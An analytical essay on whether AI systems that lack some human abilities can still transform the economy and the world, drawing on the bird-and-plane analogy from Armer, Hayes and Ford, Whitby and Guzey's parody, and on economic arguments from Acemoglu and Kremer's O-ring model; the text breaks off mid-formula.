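# Birds, Planes and AI: Whether Missing Abilities Stop a Machine from Changing the World

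## The argument from missing abilities

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much it will change the economy and social life. One common reason for expecting little change is that AI systems still fail at things people find easy. For example, a program might draft a competent legal brief but misread a conversation that any receptionist would have followed, and someone might conclude from the misreading that the program cannot matter much. The argument from missing abilities is this inference, from "the system cannot do X, which people can do" to "the system cannot transform the world". Critics often reply that aircraft changed war and travel even though they have never perched on a branch or caught a rabbit, as birds do. Most people who use the argument leave part of it unstated, so it is hard to tell whether the reply succeeds without first setting out the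 whole argument.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2024, states more of the argument than most. He estimates that AI can profitably take over about 5% of tasks in the near term, which would add 1 to 1.5% to GDP. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says of huge productivity gains from automation that "we really, really need something close to AGI for that". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Acemoglu doubts that anyone is close to building one because, in Lichtenberg's paraphrase, current models cannot read a room or connect distant ideas, and they fail where human judgment counts most.

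### The steps

Written out, the argument has four lines:

1. The system cannot do X.
2. People can do X, and X belongs to their general competence.
3. Only a system with people's general competence could transform the world.
4. Therefore this system cannot transform the world.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its three premises must accept the conclusion. But the first two premises only compare a machine with a person, and they could be true whether the machine made its owners rich or nobody bought it. Only line 3, the generality premise, connects that comparison to wages, armies and trade, so the argument depends most on that premise.

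Acemoglu's remark about AGI is an explicit version of the generality premise, which people more often leave unstated. The title of *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, by the psychologist Alison Gopnik (2026), contains the first two premises, and a reader can supply the rest. Futurism's *Companies are "over-investing in generative AI and then regretting it"* reports on an earlier interview that Acemoglu gave to the American broadcaster NPR. It sums up his case as the claim that the technology is "far too dumb to have a major impact", without a premise connecting the quality of a mind to the size of its effect.

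The plausibility of the generality premise depends on how strong a version the speaker needs. The strongest version is that no machine short of general competence can make a large difference to anything, and few people would defend that if it were stated outright. Acemoglu's version is much narrower. It covers only very large productivity gains from automation, and he thinks these would require something close to AGI, though not AGI itself. He also allows for gains from AI that lets workers offer things nobody could offer before, and he does not tie these gains to AGI. His example of such a new product is the podcast, which greatly expanded demand for news. A different defence does not rely on general competence. It treats X as a weak link that limits total output however good the machine becomes at everything else.

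The word "cannot" in premise 1 can also mislead, because often the system can do X, but not reliably enough to be left unsupervised. In a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026) carries in Chinese translation, Acemoglu says machines still lack the reliability and generality to automate whole jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, which publishes the magazine where the essay appeared, summarised it in a post reported in The Tribune's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*. He wrote that even 99% accuracy is not enough for full automation. Arithmetic supports him when a job is long. If it has a hundred steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of going right, the whole job will be free of errors about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). But a person who checks the output can catch some of those errors, so unreliability is a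 stronger argument against full automation than against using the system at all.

Line 4 is about the current system. To reach a conclusion about AI in general, a sceptic has to add that later systems will also lack X, and some sceptics decline to do so. One is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science and a critic of the industry's claims. In *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)* (2026), he thinks all nine reasons will probably stop applying someday, though most likely only after radical advances that could be a decade or more away.

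### Three conclusions from the same evidence

People cite the same missing abilities to argue that an AI system is not intelligent, that it will not replace most workers, and that it will not transform the world. All three conclusions often appear in one paragraph of an opinion column. They are logically separate, though, and several well-known sceptics hold one while denying or doubting another.

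The computer scientist Peter Denning argues that current AI systems are unlikely to reach human-level intelligence because much human skill rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. According to SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*, he also warns that these systems may create serious dangers without ever thinking like humans. These claims are compatible. Live Science's opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* similarly forecasts disappointment from AI but identifies "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives" as the chief worry.

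Missing abilities are better evidence for the conclusion about workers. Marcus reasons that AI can seldom replace a person entirely because it is good at some things and not others, and he adds that tasks are not jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that cannot do one of them cannot take over the whole job. This reasoning is sound, but it does not show that AI cannot reduce the number of workers. If a machine does the tasks it is good at, a firm that once had ten people may manage with six.

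Even if missing abilities keep AI from replacing many workers, it could still change the world. Rob Atkinson (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, rejects predictions of heavy job losses partly because, he says, AI "can't take care of toddlers in a daycare center". He also lists police officers, stonemasons, priests and flight attendants among the people whose work will remain. Yet he allows that AI might, with real luck, raise productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to 3%. Productivity doubles in about 47 years at the lower rate and about 23 years at the higher. A country that achieved the higher rate would be visibly richer within a generation, even if AI still couldn't look after toddlers.

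Conversely, many workers could lose their jobs to machines in an economy that grew hardly any faster. Acemoglu points out that automation yields large productivity gains only where the machine is much cheaper or better than the person it replaces. Where the machine is barely cheaper, automation can spread widely but add little to productivity.

The conclusion that AI won't change the world also needs a time frame. Acemoglu told NPR that AI's contribution was "not revolutionary in any shape or form", referring to roughly 1.5% of GDP over a decade, or about 0.15 percentage points a year. He also expects AI to take over 5% or so of work in that time, a figure he has called "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. In October 2026, in a Twitter debate with the economist Joshua Gans, he agreed that AI is "potentially very important and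 transformative" (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). These statements are consistent if the forecast covers ten years and the concession covers a longer period. Suleyman's summary of the essay compares AI with electricity. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but by the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electricity. A forecaster in 1881 could have been right about the next ten years and still badly wrong about electricity's eventual effects.

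### What counts as transforming the world

"Transform the world" can mean two things. A sector-level transformation is a large, lasting change in particular activities, such as war, trade or travel. An economy-wide transformation is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, visible in the growth rate of the whole economy.

A technology can transform an industry without contributing meaningfully to economic growth. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum discussion of his essay, quotes Dourado as saying that anyone who predicted online video would never contribute meaningfully to growth would have been right. People who worked in broadcasting might still say that it transformed their trade. Measurements of AI show a similar split. Fortune (2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole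 economy, but a median gain of 30% in customer support and software.

Economy-wide transformation is the larger claim, and it has a term of its own in the AI literature. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a definition for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name. Transformative AI, in his rough version, is any AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the one to farming or the one to industry. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of these ways:

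- It can perform, unaided, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as an advanced technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

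The test about jobs and wages comes fairly close to requiring general competence, but the one about surveillance and weapons does not. Karnofsky says outright that a system could qualify while lacking many abilities humans have, because his definition is based on the system's effect. The Alignment Forum entry *Transformative AI* contrasts the term with AGI and superintelligence, which refer to what a system can do.

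Karnofsky's definition leaves open the possibility of transformative AI with large gaps in its abilities, so the generality premise is not true by definition. Anyone who holds that only a generally competent machine could bring about a new industrial revolution has to give a reason. The definition does not refute the premise, though, because allowing for such a system is not evidence that one can exist.

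Luke Muehlhauser admitted in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and that this is understandable. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, adds that it is far from obvious how large a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be. Growth rates give a rough scale. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle discusses scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. At those rates an economy doubles in about 29, 13 and 5 years. She notes that broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5%, so the middle scenario resembles a boom within living memory, except that it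 might last. She compares the top scenario, which would count as economy-wide transformation on anyone's reading, to the sustained growth that took China from rural poverty to high technology in a quarter of a century.

Sceptics sometimes cite figures that fall in the wide range between broadband and China and are larger than they look. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford researcher calculates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, total output would rise by only 20%. Over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year, which is more than Coyle credits to broadband but still far from a second industrial revolution.

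Human-level AI is a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition of AGI that Karnofsky took from Wikipedia in 2016 requires a system to succeed at any intellectual task a human can perform, while "high-level machine intelligence" requires it only to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. All three terms make it easy to picture machines moving up a single scale, with humans at one point on it.

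Actual systems do not fit the picture well, because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Marcus and many others call this profile "jagged". A jagged system could outperform people at most of their paid work and still fall short of human-level AI because of a few persistent failures. Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI without AGI have this profile. In one, a system reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, and its impact comes from the few fields in which it is better than people. Such a machine could be a counterexample to the generality premise.

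### Why the comparison is with flight

An analogy applies reasoning about a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. It relies on a mapping, which pairs parts of the source with parts of the target. Someone who learns to use a computer by thinking of an office maps letters to files and drawers to folders. Much of what is true in the office is then true on the computer. For instance, a file saved in a labeled folder will still be there tomorrow, like a letter put away in a labeled drawer. But the learner would be wrong to infer that emailing a file removes it from its folder because posting a letter removes it from its drawer. Both inferences pair letters with files, but the second fails because it relies on a letter being a single physical object, which a file is not.

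The analogy uses flight to reason about AI. Birds correspond to people, and aircraft to AI systems. Perching or hunting corresponds to whatever ability X the sceptic says AI lacks, and the effect of aircraft on war and travel corresponds to the effect of AI on the world. Applied to aircraft, the argument from missing abilities would be that they cannot change war or travel because they cannot perch or hunt, and everyone knows that conclusion is false.

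The analogy usually comes from flight because birds were the obvious working model for people who wanted to build flying machines, much as humans are the only working model of general intelligence. Alexey Guzey's parody *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* uses this parallel when it presents birds as the only known "general flight" machines.

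## The case that bird-level tasks are the wrong test

Writers on AI were using the flight comparison to defend thinking machines by the early 1960s, about six decades before Guzey's parody. Most of them wanted to settle whether a computer could properly be called intelligent, or what AI researchers ought to build, and were not arguing about wages or war. Guzey applied the comparison to a different question, whether a machine with large gaps in its abilities can change the world. The earlier arguments may not answer that question, so it matters what each writer was arguing against.

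### Armer's reply to Taube

In *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961), Mortimer Taube, a philosopher by training known for his work in library science, denied that a computer plays chess in the sense that a person does. Paul Armer, who headed computing at the RAND Corporation, replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew even though it could not land in a tree. His reply appeared in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", a chapter of the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*.

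The reply is that "to fly" can't mean "to do everything a bird does", because people say the Wright machine flew even though birds do more in the air. By the same reasoning, a program that finds good moves plays chess, even if it lacks many of a human player's abilities. Taube could have answered that "fly" and "play" behave differently. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that ships swim, and it is hard to find anything in the machines that explains the difference. But if the dispute is only about a habit of speech, its outcome doesn't matter much.

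JF Ptak Science Books (2011) reproduces a 1960s bibliography that lists an earlier version of Armer's paper, as a RAND paper dated 30 September 1960 and as an article in the magazine *Datamation* for March 1963. Taube's book came out in 1961, so Armer must have added any reply to it when he revised the paper.

The same bibliography belongs to an essay by Howard Campaigne, an American intelligence analyst, who made two transport comparisons. He thought people had to build a thinking machine just as they had to build a flying machine, "no matter what the arguments against it". Yet he called it fatuous to predict that a machine would soon be chess champion. He pointed out that a cyclist would win the Olympic footraces if the rules allowed bicycles, but nobody would learn anything about running from the result. This comparison supports Taube's view of what the machine is doing, since cycling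 isn't running, but it also shows that the distinction matters little to someone who just wants to get somewhere quickly.

Armer's second idea doesn't depend on the meaning of any verb. He pictured ability as a space of many dimensions and used vehicles to explain it. A jet, a ship and a jeep all move people and goods. The jet is the fastest, the ship carries the most, and the jeep can cross rough ground where the other two are useless. Which vehicle is best depends on what needs moving and where.

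A machine is better than a person outright only if it scores at least as high on every ability in a list and higher on at least one. The first step in the argument from missing abilities is to show that the machine is not better outright, which is a very weak finding when the list is long. If a machine has an independent, even chance of beating a person at each of twenty abilities, its chance of winning at all twenty is about one in a million (1 in 2 to the power 20). Real abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the true odds would be better. Still, a sceptic who searches a long enough list will find a missing ability in almost any machine, including one that far outclasses people at everything else on the list.

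The gaps can still matter. A jet without landing gear might score low on only one measure and high on many others, but no airline would buy it. Armer's picture doesn't specify how the scores combine, so a critic of the flight comparison can accept all of it and still insist that AI lacks something essential.

Armer said he wanted a better climate for research on machine intelligence and did not expect to convert everyone who thought it impossible. For that purpose, it was enough to show that a program's failure at one thing people do is no reason to stop working on it. But that did not answer everything in Taube's book. According to Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, Taube's central complaint was that scientists overpromised. A main target was the General Problem Solver, a program that its makers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, said could simulate human problem-solving in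 many domains. Taube also worried that such speculative research would draw public money away from more pressing needs. The example of the Wright aeroplane does not answer the complaint about overpromising, because the aeroplane had already flown, and Taube objected to scientists announcing achievements in advance.

### A Turing test for flight

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. By the 1990s some AI researchers thought this "Turing test" was damaging their field, and they explained why with an analogy to flight.

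In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford first argued that the test is flawed as an experiment. A machine that gave itself away in a tenth of its remarks would nearly always lose, so researchers can't use the test to measure partial progress. The test also rewards the wrong things. At the Loebner competition, an annual contest modelled on the test, the winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges there took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

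Their deeper objection was that the test led people to overlook what AI had achieved. They quoted Frederick Allen, who wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1994 that traditional AI was "a backwater at best", partly because nobody had designed a program that could converse convincingly on even one subject. This is close to the argument from missing abilities, with conversation as the missing ability. Hayes and Ford said that Allen would be right if conversation were the goal, and that the mistake was to let anyone think it was. Critics also called expert systems, programs that apply the rules of one specialised field, brittle because they worked only in that field. Hayes and Ford replied that hardly anyone would hold that against any other kind of machine. They looked forward to owning several "idiot savants", for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns.

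For centuries, they wrote, people thought artificial flight meant building a machine that flew like a bird, and since nobody knew how birds flew, copying them was sensible. Inventors added beaks and feathered wings to their machines, and a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still included flapping wings. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on separate, clearly defined problems. The Wright brothers solved the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and the control of pitch and yaw one at a time, using devices such as box kites and launch catapults that have no counterpart in a bird.

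Hayes and Ford described the result as a machine both far better and far worse than the original. Aeroplanes fly at Mach 3, miles above the clouds, but the two doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. "No aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight," they concluded. An aircraft would fail such a test because it can't perch, but also because no bird flies at Mach 3. In a test of likeness, superiority is a defect, so anyone who wanted an aircraft to pass would have to hide the ways it outperforms a bird. Hayes and Ford compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

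The British philosopher of AI Blay Whitby had been developing the same analogy since 1987. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, remarked that engineers would probably still fail an imitation test for flight. Nobody knew how to build a practical ornithopter, an aircraft that flaps its wings, and he thought this was unimportant. People use flight for some of the same purposes as birds, such as crossing long distances quickly, but also for purposes no bird has, such as bringing a spacecraft back through the atmosphere. Whitby thought the world needed intellectual tools, and that researchers who set out to imitate people were instead building what he called intellectual statues.

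Whitby also had an economic reason for this. He argued that people adopt a new technology quickly where existing ones are clearly deficient, and slowly where it offers only a marginal improvement. Human intelligence is not in short supply, so a machine that does what people already do well has little to offer. If he is right, the most valuable machines will be good at things people do badly. People will tend to be able to do the work these machines can't, so a long list of missing abilities is less worrying than it looks. His reasoning assumes that human labour stays cheap enough to fill the gaps, and that passing work between people and machines adds little expense.

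Both papers guessed badly about conversation. Hayes and Ford thought it might always be beyond computers. Whitby predicted that probably no machine would ever pass the Turing test, perhaps because nobody would see much use for one that could. But *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes generative models that can appear human-like in conversation to ordinary people, without preprogramming or special tricks. Whitby was also wrong about demand, since people turned out to want machines they could talk to. The main argument of both papers survives because it didn't depend on computers being unable to converse. Still, the mistake exposes a weakness in the comparison with flight. Airliners still don't land on branches, and nobody expects future ones to, whereas an AI ability that seemed permanently missing in 1995 arrived within thirty years.

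### The birds' own sceptic

In 2010 the webcomic Dresden Codak published *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, written as if by a bird named Roger Puffin, Professor of Sleeping with One Leg Up at the Massachusetts Institute of Flying. Puffin's society has gliders but no powered aircraft, and he assures his readers that true artificial flight is little more than fantasy.

Puffin defines flight as powered, feathered locomotion by flapping wings. By this definition, bats and insects don't truly fly, though he gives penguins some credit because they still carry the gene. His standard for "Strong A.F." is the Tern Test, devised by the pioneer Alan Tern, in which an artificial flier must convince an average bird that it is a flying bird. He also doubts that anyone could copy the millions of cells in a wing. Even a perfect copy might not satisfy him, because the essence of flight might lie deeper,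 in which case the engineers would have made "a hollow doll".

Each step parodies something familiar from the debate about AI. "Strong A.F." plays on the philosopher John Searle's term "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, and the hollow doll recalls his objection that a program only simulates thinking. The best joke is that Puffin defines "flight" to include feathers and flapping, so no evidence about machines could change his mind. Armer had made the same complaint about chess in a sentence, but Puffin shows how reasonable the mistake feels to whoever makes it.

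Near the end, Puffin lets slip that many weaker fliers have already lost their jobs to gliders. He concludes only that birds shouldn't hurry to make themselves obsolete. This is an odd admission from someone who is still arguing that gliding isn't flight, because it shows that gliders have already started to change his world.

### Guzey's parody, move by move

Puffin's aside became the main subject of an essay twelve years later. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022), by Alexey Guzey, who writes about science and its institutions, satirizes people who dismiss AI systems for their gaps. Guzey plays a commentator who has seen aircraft and doesn't think they will amount to much. A note at the top warns that parts of the essay were written by GPT-3, a language model with well-known gaps that OpenAI released in 2020, and may contain untrue facts.

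The narrator begins by describing a plane he has been on as a big, loud metal tube with a strange smell and a tiny seat. He overlooks the fact that it carried him through the sky at several hundred miles an hour. Guzey is mocking people who try a chatbot for an evening, find it unimpressive and generalise from that.

The next missing ability is "general flight", which birds have and artificial flying machines lack because they are incredibly specialised. The corresponding claim about minds is centuries old. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes René Descartes, who called reason "a universal instrument" and held that a machine needed a particular arrangement of parts for each action. Descartes concluded that no machine could, in practice, have enough parts to cope with everything life presents. But he allowed in the same passage that machines might do many things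 as well as people or better. He was denying that machines could be general, and he drew no conclusion about how much difference specialised ones could make.

Some people do cite AI's missing abilities as a reason to worry less about it. In a comment that Monmouth University published with a poll on attitudes to AI, the computer scientist Richard Scherl said people worried about harm from the technology should keep in mind that there was still "a huge gap between what machines can do and human-level intelligence". He wasn't claiming that AI would have no effect, since he also said it could have both good and bad results. But the gap is a reason to worry less only if much of the possible harm depends on human-level intelligence. Applied to planes, the same reasoning would be that a city should worry less about bombers because they can't perch.

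Guzey's narrator adds that after two centuries of balloons and one of aeroplanes, building a general flight machine has proved "much harder than anticipated". *Skeptic* magazine used almost the same words to introduce a critique of AI by the computer scientist Peter Kassan, describing it as a review of why the problem is "harder than anyone anticipated". The claim was fair enough about AI when Kassan wrote, some time after March 2005, and it may be fair about mechanical birds. But the difficulty of building a copy of a bird has no bearing on whether an airline can sell tickets.

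The narrator's first example is a video of an eagle that catches a goat, throws it off a cliff and eats it. He observes that no plane has ever done this, "Not even a tech demo." Guzey is mocking the habit of choosing a vivid feat that some animal or child performs and treating it as the standard. Readers of the parody soon objected to that standard. One could easily imagine an aircraft that dragged a goat off a cliff and digested it in a bioreactor to charge its battery. But nobody would build it, because aircraft have better sources of energy, such as hydrocarbons or solar power, which the reader called cheats.

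An eagle hunts because it needs fuel, but an aircraft gets its fuel another way, so a flying machine does not need to hunt. AI may not need some human abilities for the same reason. A clerk has to remember faces, sense when the manager is busy and find the filing room, but a program that replaces the filing system does not have to do any of these things.

However, many of the abilities that sceptics cite are in demand, unlike goat-hunting. Rob Atkinson's example was looking after toddlers, and parents pay a great deal for that. Another reader of the parody suggested that people are specialised for motor control and humour, and that most capabilities require neither. That is plausible for humour, but a large share of paid work consists of moving objects by hand. So each ability has to be checked separately, by asking whether anyone wants the result and whether a machine can produce it another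 way. It can be harder than it seems to know in advance what people will want. Whitby, for example, wrongly thought that nobody would want a machine that could hold a conversation.

The narrator turns from the eagle to a cuckoo chick, which pushes its rivals' eggs out of the nest. He expects readers to object that this has nothing to do with flight, and he accuses them of missing the point. He says that building a general flight machine is about performing in the real world, where planes "can't even match a cuckoo chick", not about "Goodharting" flight benchmarks by going high and fast. The term refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

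Sceptics have said much the same about machines that win games. Mind Matters (2020), an outlet often critical of claims for AI, discussed AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and beat its predecessor 100 games to none. The article argued that such programs succeed because in games "The map is the territory". Checkers, for example, consists only of the pieces, the board and the rules, so a victory doesn't show that machines are developing human-like capacities.

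Of the claims Guzey mocks, this one has the most merit, and his comparison is weakest here. Flying high and fast is most of what a passenger or an air force pays for, whereas a record at Go has little value in itself and matters mainly as a sign of other abilities. Mind Matters was asking whether that sign could be trusted. The parody would be fair to a sceptic who dismissed a machine that writes working software quickly and cheaply, since people want the software, but it is less fair to someone who doubts that a good exam score predicts good work on the job.

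The third bird is a hummingbird, which holds steady in what the narrator calls essentially a tornado, while any plane in the same air would be lost. The parallel claim is that AI works in tidy conditions and fails in untidy ones. Lucy Eisenberg's *A Jangling Noise of Words* (2024), a reprinted excerpt from her August 1965 *Harper's* article, describes an early example. Pandemonium, a program Oliver Selfridge built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to recognise letters, could read "RAT" but not "Rat".

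A failure like that rules a machine out if it has to handle whatever conditions arise, but people can often change or avoid the difficult ones. Around the time Eisenberg was writing, American banks were printing account numbers on cheques in a typeface designed for machines, so that equipment far worse than a clerk at reading handwriting could sort them. Pilots do something similar when they fly around a storm. The harder cases for AI are those where nobody can simplify the conditions beforehand, such as when a confused patient describes a pain.

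After the videos, the parody claims that birds flap up to three times a second and the fastest aircraft only 0.3 times, that planes must stop to refuel, and that birds use far less energy to lift the same weight. Several of these claims are doubtful, but the joke works even if they are false. The flapping rate measures a bird's method of flying, so a fixed-wing aircraft scores zero however well it flies. People make the same mistake when they fault a program for not working as a brain does. The energy claim corresponds to the common remark that a human brain runs on about 20 watts while AI needs whole data centres. The parody dismisses this objection a little too quickly, because energy costs money, and a machine that needs too much of it will stay in the laboratory however capable it is. But the important comparison is between the cost of each useful result from the machine and the cost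 of getting the same result from a person.

Next the narrator argues that birds' jobs are safe for the foreseeable future, since pigeons carry messages and cargo and hawks hunt. If planes do improve, he says, birds can move to other work. Planes can't navigate by themselves, so pigeons might specialise in complicated messages, pilot the planes, or fly alongside and correct their course. They can also invest in their children's education. People are often given the same reassurances about automation: they will supervise the machines, keep the difficult cases and retrain. Guzey makes these reassurances absurd by applying them to pigeons, which can't retrain. People have changed occupations many times before, so birds and people differ more here than elsewhere in the comparison. But the narrator's advice is for birds whose work planes have already taken over, and he overlooks that a technology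 that forces every pigeon to find a new career has already had a large effect.

In the conclusion, the narrator says he can't see how the flying machines of the day could fundamentally change war, business or travel. He places true spaceflight in "the true lunatic-territory", where Guzey presumably thinks commentators put forecasts of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He ends by asking how machines that can't match "a bird toddler" could displace most bird jobs.

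Comparisons with toddlers are nearly as old as the computer. In a June 1966 *New Yorker* passage reproduced in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play*, Jacob Brackman wrote that computers would master what children and some animals can do before they sent office workers off to retrain. His examples were playing games, recognising patterns, solving easy problems and reading sentences. He said this order "stands to reason", but a machine that can add up a payroll threatens the payroll clerk whether or not it can read a sentence. Machines have since learned to do most of what he listed, so anyone who still accepts his ordering has less reason to feel safe than he had.

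Judging a machine by the abilities it lacks sometimes leads to a correct forecast. American Heritage reports that in the 1970s nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old. Researchers narrowed their goals, and many industrial applications followed in the 1980s, but most didn't succeed. A sceptic who had pointed to the four-year-old and predicted disappointment would have been right about that decade, though perhaps for the wrong reason, since those systems also did poorly at many of the narrow tasks they were built for. Guzey's parody applies only to AI systems that, like its aeroplane, are already superb at something people badly want.

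Guzey's narrator also conflates the claim that planes won't displace most bird jobs with the claim that they won't change the world. The claim about jobs is largely true, since eagles still hunt and cuckoos still empty nests, but it is false that planes won't change war or travel. The essay's title states only the claim about jobs.

### From the name to the effects

Norbert Wiener (1960) argued before Guzey that machines with less than human intelligence could matter a great deal. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote that machines often "transcend man in the performance of tasks" even when they do not surpass human intelligence. He thought that because machines act so much faster than people, they could be both effective and dangerous before anyone understood what they were doing. His argument does not use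 the comparison with flight, and it gives a mechanism, speed, that the comparison leaves out.

Armer was also interested in the effects of machines, but he kept that subject apart from the Wright aeroplane. In *Testimony Before the Commission on Manpower, Automation and Technology*, Armer (1965) discussed how hard it is to find out what automation does to an industry. A manager can't tell, because he can't run an experiment in which only the automation changes. The dispute over chess doesn't have this problem. Anyone can see that an aeroplane flies, but finding out what automation did to a factory requires knowing what the factory would have been like without its machines.

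Hayes and Ford came closer to connecting the two subjects. They wrote that AI was "fuelling technical revolutions and changing the world", often inside cameras, copiers and cars whose makers never used the word "intelligent". But they offered this as evidence that the field was succeeding by a better standard than Turing's. They used the flight comparison to support that standard, and their conclusion was about what researchers should aim for.

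The difference affects how much each writer has to prove. To show that "flying" doesn't require perching, Armer needed one aeroplane that everyone agreed could fly. Hayes and Ford, like Whitby, were arguing that research needn't imitate nature, so they needed a case in which giving up imitation had worked. Guzey has to prove more. Aircraft changed war and travel because they did well what armies and travellers wanted, and because what they couldn't do seldom got in the way. Someone who applies the comparison to AI has to claim that both conditions hold there too, and facts about birds don't establish either one.

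The comparison has since returned to its older use, in arguments about design like those of the 1990s. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, which has little on wages or growth, Banerjee (2025) argues that AI systems need not think like humans in all respects. His examples are the Go program AlphaGo, GPT-style language models, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. All three perform well by methods unlike human reasoning. He adds that slow neurons and limited memory constrain human thought, and that engineers have no need to copy these limits.

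Banerjee concedes that the analogy with flight "may also be misleading". The laws that govern flight are physical and well understood, whereas intelligence is tied to goals, values and context. Whitby had noticed that aerodynamics describes flight without mentioning birds or aeroplanes, and that AI had no comparable account of intelligence. An aircraft designer can therefore ignore birds and work from lift and drag, but someone judging an AI system can often compare it only with a person.

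Banerjee's other reservation is a practical one. In hospitals, courts and self-driving cars, people want to be able to follow a system's reasoning, which may be easier if it reasons somewhat as humans do. Passengers don't care whether an aeroplane resembles a bird, but a doctor who has to sign off on a machine's diagnosis may not use it if she can't follow how the machine reached it.

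## The case that missing abilities hold back the rest

A diagnosis that no doctor will sign is worth little, no matter how often the machine that made it is right. Sceptics who point this out have a better case than those who list things machines can't do, because they explain how failure at one task can reduce the value of success at another. The strongest defence of the argument from missing abilities generalises this point. It replaces the generality premise with the claim that most work consists of tasks that depend on one another, so an AI that can't do some of them adds less value by doing the others.

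In this version of the argument, lacking an ability X limits what the machine can do with its other abilities, whether or not it resembles a person. A sceptic has to show that X is more like landing, which a plane must be able to do to be useful, than like perching, which it can do without.

### One bad O-ring

The title of Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer built his model to explain why some countries are so much richer than others, but it also makes the sceptics' argument about AI precise.

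A firm makes something in n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. Someone with a q of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. Expected output depends on all the q's multiplied together:

E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B

Here k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes mistakes.

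Suppose AI does nine of ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 and the tenth at 0.2. The product keeps about 18% of its value. Raising the nine tasks to the maximum quality of 1 would increase this only to 20%, while raising the tenth to 0.99 would increase it to 90%. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. This assumption matters for AI because programs are easy to copy. If a program misreads a customer, a company gains nothing by running a thousand copies that all make the same mistake.

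Multiplying the qualities also makes skill at the tenth task very valuable when the other nine are done well. If the other nine workers each have a quality of 0.5, improving the tenth from 0.2 to 0.99 adds almost nothing. If they are at 0.99, the same improvement adds 72% of the product's full value. This is why, in Kremer's model, the best secretaries end up working with the best lawyers. Similarly, the better AI gets at most of a job, the more a firm will pay to have the rest done well, by a person or by a better machine. A sceptic can therefore use the model to argue that a gap in AI's abilities loses firms money now, but the model also implies that engineers have a strong reason to close the gap.

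Kremer also considers work done in stages, where workers can catch a mistake before putting more effort into a defective item. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the result was acceptable. In the model, the best workers do the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most valuable work. Firms can use AI in the same way, with the machine drafting and a person finishing, so that its failures waste some drafts but don't ruin the product. But output is still limited by how much the person can finish, just as Rembrandt's workshop was limited by how many faces he could paint.

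### How low is the ceiling?

How much the wait for Rembrandt matters depends on whether more of everything else can make up for fewer faces. Economists usually describe this with a formula for two groups of tasks:

Y = (a·A^r + (1−a)·L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s−1)/s

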